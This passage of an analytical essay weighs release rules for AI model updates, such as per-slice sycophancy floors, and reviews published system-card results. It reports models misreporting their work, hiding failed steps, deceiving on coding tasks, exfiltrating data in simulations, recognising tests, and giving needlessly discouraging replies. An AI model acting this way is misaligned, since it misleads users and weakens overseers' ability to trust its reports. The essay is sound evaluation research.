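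The choice of protected slices therefore determines the outcome, and traffic is a poor basis for that choice. Anthropic plans separate tests for high-stakes subjects such as law, parenting, health and finance, where it found people asking about medication doses, infant care and immigration. Some of them said they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. High stakes and a lack of professional help are good reasons to protect a slice, but topic labels only roughly match the stakes. For example, a question about whether God wants someone to stop taking their medication would probably fall under spirituality rather than health.

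The combined rule resembles Spotify's, which requires at least one metric to improve, guardrails to hold and no detected deterioration. Schultzberg and colleagues contrast this with a single score that combines all the metrics. They argue that a good score takes long research and wide agreement within the company, and that a complicated one leaves people unsure what their results mean. A combined rule still weighs slices against each other implicitly, through its margins and its list of protected slices, but people can see which condition failed. Schultzberg and colleagues also want the whole rule in writing, so that all teams apply the same standards. This matters most for the watch list, because the developer can ignore the slices on it if the rule states no consequence.

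### The case for the average

An average weights every conversation equally. Per 10,000 conversations, blocking the release would prevent 36 sycophantic ones about spirituality but allow 339 on other topics, so it would reduce harm overall only if a sycophantic reply about spirituality is more than 9.4 times as harmful as one elsewhere. Giving more weight to all deeply personal conversations wouldn't justify the block, because conversations about relationships are personal too, and the candidate is less sycophantic in those. If sycophancy counted ten times as much in both relationships and spirituality, the block would prevent harm equivalent to 360 ordinary sycophantic conversations and allow harm equivalent to 1,095.

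Detecting a change in the average also takes fewer random conversations than detecting one in a small slice. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the developer needs about 1,200 random conversations per model to detect the fall in the average from 9.05% to 6.02%. Only about 36 of them would be about spirituality, but the developer needs about 210 spirituality conversations per model to detect the rise there.

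Blocking a release also harms some users, who are easy to overlook because nothing changes for them. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, point out that the status quo isn't neutral. They discuss medical software already in use that may serve minorities badly without anyone saying so, but the point applies equally to the current model. If the assistant handles a million conversations a week, each week of delay means about 30,000 more sycophantic conversations than the candidate would have produced.

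How much this matters depends on how long the block lasts and whether the developer would have repaired the slice anyway. A two-week delay may be worthwhile if the slice would otherwise never be repaired, but it achieves much less if the developer would repair it just as quickly after a release.

Someone could accept the counting but give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Vandersluis and Savulescu favor this idea, which they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On his Priority View, benefits to worse-off people count for more, though large enough benefits to others can still outweigh them. A crude way to apply it is to square each slice's rate before taking the usage-weighted average, so that each point counts for more where the rate is already high. The current model then scores 122 and the candidate 80, where lower is better. The candidate stays ahead until the developer raises the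 rates to the sixth power. Relationships is the reason, since it is also a bad slice, has four times the traffic of spirituality, and improves. (A slice's rate is only a rough measure of how badly off its users are.)

Only a rule based almost entirely on the worst slice would block the candidate, whose worst rate is 32%, compared with 25% for the current model. But such a rule would also rank a model with a 24% rate in every slice above the current model, even though sycophancy in work advice would quadruple.

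### The case for separate guarantees

The main objection to averages is that one person's gain doesn't make up for another person's loss. *Separateness of persons*, an article from an online introduction to utilitarianism, traces the objection to John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Putting up with a painful dentist's appointment is sensible because the same person benefits later. Rawls complained that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, and Nozick complained that the person who suffers the loss gets nothing that outweighs it.

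The article's reply is that everyone who would benefit is also a separate person with only one life. Refusing every trade that leaves somebody worse off would rule out taxing the rich to help the poor, a policy most people accept. The lack of compensation for spirituality users therefore counts against releasing the candidate, but it isn't enough on its own to block the release.

The objection also applies less directly to topics than to people. Someone who asks about spirituality today may ask about a job tomorrow, so the same person can have both the gain and the loss. If a user's other conversations have the usual mix of topics, the candidate lowers that user's overall chance of a sycophantic reply unless more than about 23% of their conversations are about spirituality. Most users are probably below that, but a few may talk about little else. Such compensation is much rarer across languages,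 because someone who writes only Lao doesn't benefit from better replies in English. The same 12-point rise is therefore harder to justify in a language slice. Giving extra weight to bad slices doesn't capture this difference. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012) similarly faults the Priority View for overlooking both the case for trade-offs within one life and the competing claims of different people.

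Severe harm to one person can also outweigh small benefits to many. In a thought experiment by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man called Jones is trapped in severe pain in a television station's transmitter room, and freeing him would interrupt a football game for a huge audience. Most people think the station should help Jones, however many are watching. Similarly, the sycophancy rate gives every sycophantic reply the same weight, even though a thousand inflated compliments about cover letters may not outweigh one reply that encourages somebody's delusion.

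Parfit showed that always favoring one large claim over many small ones can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a community of just over a million people chooses, once for each member, between giving that member an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minute gives everyone about two.

Model updates can work the same way. In one example, ten slices all start at 20%, and each of ten updates lowers the rate by 1 point in nine slices and raises it by 5 points in the other one. If a different slice gets worse each time, accepting all ten updates brings every slice down to 16%, while a strict no-regression rule leaves them all at 20%. But if the same slice gets worse each time, accepting them all leaves it at 70% and the others at 10%. The developer can find out which case is closer to reality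 by recording each slice's changes over many updates. Slices with little training data seem most likely to get worse repeatedly. A limit on each slice's cumulative rise would catch that without blocking every isolated increase.

A bad result on one slice may also be a sign of a wider fault. After Anthropic trained Claude on relationship scenarios, sycophancy fell across its guidance topics, so a sharp rise in one topic while others improve needs an explanation. The candidate might have learned to question users' claims about other people but not their claims to a special purpose or insight. It would then also do badly in conversations that the four slices don't separate, such as those with someone convinced they have made a great scientific discovery. The 12-point rise alone doesn't show that the fault is wider, but it is a good reason to read the conversations before releasing the candidate,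 and what staff find may justify blocking the release.

Anthropic worked on relationships before spirituality because relationships had the most sycophantic conversations, though not the highest rate. Choosing by count makes sense when staff time is limited. In the invented example, work advice and relationships tie on this criterion, with 300 sycophantic conversations each per 10,000 under the current model, compared with 60 for spirituality. The developer would also have to consider harm and ease of repair.

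But deciding what to fix first is different from deciding what may get worse. Anthropic left spirituality for later, but it didn't accept a rise in sycophancy there, and its choice doesn't show that it would have. It also found the problem by breaking down the average. The example therefore supports measuring every slice and using totals to set priorities, but it doesn't show whether any slice should be able to block a release.

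### Floors and equal rates

A per-slice floor doesn't require slices to have the same rate. A model with a 32% sycophancy rate in every slice would satisfy a rule requiring equal rates, even though it is worse than the candidate for people asking about work, health and relationships, and no better for people asking about spirituality. Philosophers call this levelling down. Under a per-slice floor, raising the sycophancy rate in a good slice never helps a model pass.

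Levelling down happens in practice. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can start by classifying more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains and they insist on equality, they can close it by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps nobody.

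Standard methods do this because they are designed to achieve equality with the smallest loss of accuracy. Changing the predictions the system is least sure of reduces accuracy least, and both groups have such predictions, so the methods raise one group and lower the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. They warn that it can also arise when a developer uses equality only to choose between finished models, as a release rule does.

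Their alternative, a "minimum rate constraint", is a per-slice floor. It could require, for example, that a system find at least a set share of cancers in every group. On a standard income dataset, the constraint raised the share of women who received a positive decision without lowering the share for men. Reaching the same degree of equality this way usually lowers accuracy more, because the system has to change predictions made with higher confidence.

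A developer might answer that it would never choose the 32% model because it cares about both equality and the average. Parfit (2012) rejects the corresponding defense in philosophy. A theory that values equality for its own sake still implies that levelling down makes things better in one way, even if worse overall, and he thinks a theory should also be judged on such implications.

Blocking a release can have a similar effect even under a floor, if the failing slice is no worse than before and the others have improved. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified as temporary pressure. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licenses until the courts settled the matter. Blocking a release that most customers want can likewise push a developer to repair a slice that few of them use. This pressure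 justifies a block only if a repair is feasible and somebody is working on it.

### Releasing the candidate for some slices

The developer could also use the better model for each slice, sending spirituality conversations to the current model and everything else to the candidate. The rates would be 3%, 4%, 18% and 20%, and the average would be 5.66%, lower than with either model alone. This would meet the no-regression rule and the varying limits, although relationships and spirituality would still be above 10%.

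Vandersluis and Savulescu defend this approach in medicine, where they call it selective deployment. Researchers at Cambridge used data on almost a million women to build a tool that predicts how breast cancer will develop, and released it only for women. About one patient in a hundred is a man, and there was too little data to make reliable predictions for men. Leaving men out made them no worse off, including them could have harmed them, and delaying the release would have denied the tool to many women.

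Vandersluis and Savulescu find the case harder when the excluded group has suffered historic injustice. Google's skin-disease software had only 46 images of the darkest skin type among the 16,530 in its training data. If such software helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones, they would release it for light-skinned patients alone while the developer urgently collected more data. They add that a company as rich as Google might reasonably be expected to have collected the data already. The same could be said of a large AI developer whose model performs poorly in one language.

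The first difficulty for a chat assistant is recognizing the slice before replying. Suppose a classifier sends 80% of spirituality conversations to the current model, along with 2% of other conversations by mistake. The rate in spirituality would be 22.4% instead of 20%, and the average would be about 5.8%. Because spirituality is rare, about 45% of the conversations sent to the current model would be about something else. Conversations also change topic, and switching models halfway could suddenly change the tone or opinions expressed. Languages are much easier to tell apart than topics. If a developer can't reliably identify the group, Vandersluis and Savulescu favor delaying the release for everyone, at least where the group would otherwise be harmed.

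Running two models also costs money, and the excluded users miss the candidate's other improvements, perhaps including better honesty or safety. After several updates, the developer might have slices on many different versions, each needing its own tests. The worst problem is that the developer has less incentive to repair the slice once 97% of traffic has the new model. Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for the exclusion and that developers carry out their plans to end it on time. They also insist on telling the excluded group what is happening and why. A developer could make a similar commitment to end the exclusion on time by publishing an expiry date for it.

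They suggest that developers might instead include the weaker group and tell its members how accurate the tool is for them. This seems less promising for sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which warning labels changed people's opinions of a sycophantic system but didn't reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt.

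### A companion limit on harshness

Someone eventually has to repair the spirituality slice, whether the developer blocks the candidate or releases part of it. If the only limit is on sycophancy, a bad repair can pass. For example, if 40 of 100 users deserve criticism and the model criticizes all 100, its sycophancy rate is zero, but it is needlessly harsh to 60 people.

Training against sycophancy can make a model too critical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model identify the other people affected by a user's conflict, simulate whether each would accept a given reply, and learn to prefer replies acceptable to all of them. They tested the method on Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, using the top-rated reply as the verdict. Before training, the model sided with 75.0% of the users who were in the wrong. Training reduced this to 34.1%, but the model also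 blamed more users who had done nothing wrong. On another dataset, which described each conflict from both sides, the trained model blamed both narrators about as often as it excused both, so its errors there didn't lean toward criticism. The risk extends beyond research models, since measurements also found a rise in discouraging replies in Claude Sonnet 5.

The harshness limit has to apply to the same slice, because an average hides a slice's harshness as easily as its sycophancy. If retraining cut sycophancy in spirituality from 32% to 8% but raised needless harshness from 5% to 30%, average harshness would rise by only 0.75 points. The test also needs enough users who are right, and a stress test built from conversations in which earlier models were sycophantic contains few of them.

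A model can also lower its sycophancy rate by avoiding judgment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one version to be neutral, and it took an explicit position in only 0.6% of its replies to people who described harmful actions or plans. But it often accepted the user's framing, and told someone who had cheated on a girlfriend that their feelings were valid. A grader that counts only explicit endorsements would pass such replies, so the developer should also report how often the model takes a position.

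Stubbornness is a related risk when users challenge an answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that making models less likely to give in to unsupported pressure often made them less willing to accept real evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models that defer more to users also tend to adopt more of what reliable sources tell them. The trade-off may partly reflect how researchers run the tests. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when a model has to stop before it finishes reasoning, but not when it has enough room to finish. A release test should therefore allow full-length replies and count both justified and unjustified changes of answer.

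Questions about spirituality have no equivalent of a Reddit verdict, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues caution that Reddit users don't represent every culture. For general advice, they instead compared how often the model and human advisers endorsed what the user was doing. Their training reduced the gap from 17.8 to 8.0 points on average. This measure penalizes both too much agreement and too little, but a model could match the human rate exactly while endorsing the wrong users, because its errors would cancel out. The developer therefore still needs people to judge individual replies.

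## How published model releases have handled weak slices

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models, and these usually list the new model's test results next to an older model's. The cards therefore show some of the slices that got worse and what the developer did about them, but they give much less detail about the rule used to decide on release.

### Regressions in GPT-5

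OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a little over three months after it rolled back the GPT-4o update. In the meantime it had trained directly against sycophancy, using sycophancy scores for replies as a reward signal. On an offline test of conversations that could bring out bad replies, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. The gpt-5-main score is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, not far from the falls of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early live tests. If the same grader produced both the training reward and the offline scores, part of the offline fall could come from the model learning what that grader scores well. The live figures are somewhat better evidence because they come from a random sample of replies to real users.

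OpenAI split these sycophancy results only by free and paying users, and gave no starting rates, sample sizes or intervals for either group. Without the starting rates, outside readers can't tell which group had the lower rate afterwards. If sycophancy fell from 12% to 3.7% among free users and from 16% to 4% among paying users, paying users would still have the higher rate despite the larger fall.

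OpenAI broke its honesty results into finer slices. On impossible coding tasks, gpt-5-thinking was deceptive 17% of the time, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3. The rate fell from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% on questions about missing images. OpenAI had trained the model on all three kinds of situation. The model improved less on AbstentionBench, a public test that includes questions with no proper answer. The share of cases in which it correctly declined to answer rose from 44% to 53%. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the training helped most in the situations it targeted.

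In the coding tasks, deception fell for 10 of 11 types of obstacle. OpenAI didn't discuss the eleventh. That result may reflect a real weakness or chance, and readers would need to know the number of tasks of each type to tell which.

The regressions OpenAI did discuss were in its tests of disallowed content. These tests used long conversations representative of real use, in several languages, and OpenAI reported the results by type of content. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main did significantly better on two types of illicit advice and significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI released it anyway, explained each regression and promised to follow up. This is the clearest published example of a slice failing without blocking a release, although the slices are safety categories rather than measures of sycophancy or honesty.

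OpenAI explained the weaker result on threatening hate speech by noting that another of its models, o4-mini, performed similarly, scoring 0.724. The score is the share of replies that aren't unsafe, so o4-mini gave unsafe replies to more than a quarter of these deliberately difficult prompts. The comparison shows that OpenAI had tolerated such a score before, but people moving from GPT-4o still got a model that handled threatening hate speech worse.

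The explanation for sexually exploitative content is stronger. OpenAI's researchers read the replies and found that they broke policy but were low severity. The combined rule in the previous section requires roughly this for a slice on the watch list, but it also requires a date for the fix, which OpenAI did not set.

The model also scored lower in three other categories, including non-violent hate, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI attributed these results to natural noise. They could equally be real regressions that the test was too small to confirm. If a category had 200 conversations per model and the share of safe replies truly fell from 85% to 80%, the difference would be significant only about a quarter of the time.

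The release shows that OpenAI did not block a launch for every significant regression in a content category. It may still have had an absolute floor that gpt-5-main met in every category.

One gap in the GPT-5 tests was emotional dependency and mental distress. OpenAI considered these slices important but wrote that they were hard to measure, partly because few conversations involved them. A later OpenAI addendum introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a practical way to get enough data for a rare slice, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

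### Categories in the GPT-6 cards

OpenAI published results for more kinds of users and situations with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of the main content test. It did better in all six categories for users under 18, which include emotional reliance and eating disorders. It did worse on hate in requests with images, but not significantly.

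OpenAI's way of choosing these conversations may make such results look better than they are. It built the main content test, like the mental-health tests, around cases that existing models handled poorly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are therefore not typical of real traffic, but the selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on a fixed 10% of prompts, and half of those prompts are the same for both. On a test made of the older model's failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one half the time, even though they are equally good overall. The distortion is smaller if the cases came from models older than either one being compared. A no-regression rule needs at least some prompts that the developer picked without regard to how any model did on them.

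The hallucination test has the same weakness, since OpenAI built it from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra for deception toward users without the standard instructions that discourage it in OpenAI's own products. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks about four times as often as Astra, and when a search tool was unavailable, it failed to admit this about ten times as often. Unlike the GPT-5 card, OpenAI's discussion of the coding result doesn't break it down by type of obstacle.

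The table of contents for OpenAI's Astra card has no heading for sycophancy in the chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to make sycophancy evaluations part of its deployment process, and it may well still run them. But the card has no sycophancy section where readers could check whether Astra flatters people more in one language or subject than another.

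One table in the card does show an overall rate alongside the rates for each category. It covers simulated office work in which an agent can cause unintended harm, such as making an unauthorized purchase. Giving Astra a policy on when to ask for the user's approval lowered its overall rate of bad outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%. Unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while improper disclosure of data rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. The rise is small enough to be noise, but the table doesn't include the counts needed to check.

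OpenAI later added results for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, and these show a clearer regression. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it gained 0.3 and 0.7 points on two versions of HealthBench, a test of health answers, and lost 3.8 and 3.0 points on the other two. OpenAI pointed out that the model's answers were shorter, by about 45% on the standard version, and so covered fewer of the details that earn points. This may be a fair defense, because a short answer can be more useful than a long one. But a developer that allowed a drop of at most 2 points on each version would still have had to decide in advance whether shorter answers could excuse a larger drop.

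### Missing sample sizes

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. The first copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening they were back to the original figures. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate, and that most evaluations vary within a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run.

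Changes of this size can decide whether a model meets a floor. With a 3% limit, Astra would have failed on one of the two published figures and passed on the other. Noise of a few points is also as large as the 2-point margin in the previous section's no-regression rule.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items. OpenAI's change log lists six revisions to the card that September, and none added the number. With 100 items, a rate of about 4% has a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 10%, which is too wide to show whether the true rate is below a 5% limit. With 10,000 items, the interval would be less than one percentage point wide.

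OpenAI does give counts elsewhere in the same document. To compare GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated 50,319 internal coding tasks with each and had the results labeled for misbehavior. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. Readers can calculate from these counts that chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. Minor flags also fell, from 19.67% to 14.80% of tasks, with some of the largest decreases in deception and concealed uncertainty. But flags for exfiltration (transferring data to places it shouldn't go) increased. Both models faced the same tasks, so a change in the mix of tasks can't explain the increase.

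What an outsider can check therefore varies a lot from test to test:

| Test | How OpenAI divided the results | Information about precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, live sycophancy | Free and paying users | None |
| GPT-5, disallowed content | Type of content | Which changes were significant |
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucinations | Reasoning setting | No number of items |
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreak prompts | Type of risk | 95% intervals |
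| GPT-6 Sol, simulated coding | Severity and type of misbehavior | Number of tasks and of serious flags |

(Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.) OpenAI stated no minimum score for any of these tests.

### Claude Sonnet 5

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic and hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Publishing both results is good practice, because a card with only the gains would have hidden the regression.

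Anthropic's summary gives the direction of these changes but no rates, sample sizes or limit for either behavior. Readers can't tell from it whether discouraging replies increased in every subject or mainly in one, such as relationship advice.

The card has separate sections on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety and elections. Anthropic also acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and it reports three multilingual benchmarks, but these are in the chapter on capabilities. The headings on honesty cover factual hallucinations, a test called MASK and the uncritical reporting of flawed results, and none mentions language.

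### Incomplete reports in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's results for the two models. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might tell a user that a task is finished without mentioning that one step failed.

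This is closer to a localized regression in honesty than anything in the GPT-5 results, since one kind of dishonesty got worse while most other measures held steady. OpenAI listed it among the main safety findings and released both models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a heading for a test called Blocker Deception, which probably measures this behavior. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, has the same heading, so OpenAI may be able to track the problem across releases.

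OpenAI responded differently when the same models became less resistant to jailbreaks. It adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial fix. A stricter response to this regression is defensible because jailbreaks can help someone carry out a serious attack. But incomplete reports make it harder for people to supervise a model's work, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for testing deception when it released GPT-6 Astra.

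Mowshowitz is less reassured than OpenAI by the similar scores on the other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and he argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a model's score can stay steady while its behavior gets worse. If he is right, a model could meet every floor in testing but fall below some in ordinary use.

### Internal limits

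OpenAI does publish numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it lists four biology tests and the score on each that indicates "High" capability, which requires extra safeguards. The threshold is 31% on a test of virology troubleshooting and 54% on questions about laboratory protocols. GPT-6 Sol scored above two of the four thresholds and below the other two, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI therefore uses the scores to inform its judgment, but they don't fully determine it. Outsiders can still see how far the model was from each threshold.

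OpenAI may have similar numbers internally for honesty and sycophancy. It mentions a "safety bar" in the Astra card, and it also has alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use, though it doesn't give a passing score when describing them. It writes an internal report on its safeguards against catastrophic misuse but publishes only a summary, withholding details that could help attackers. The lack of a published floor is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has none.

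Keeping limits secret is harder to justify for sycophancy, because an attacker would gain little from knowing the permitted rate in Portuguese. Publishing them would also make it easier to judge a developer's excuses. When OpenAI compared GPT-5's result on threatening hate speech with o4-mini's, nobody outside the company could tell whether that comparison was part of its release rule or a justification made after seeing the score.
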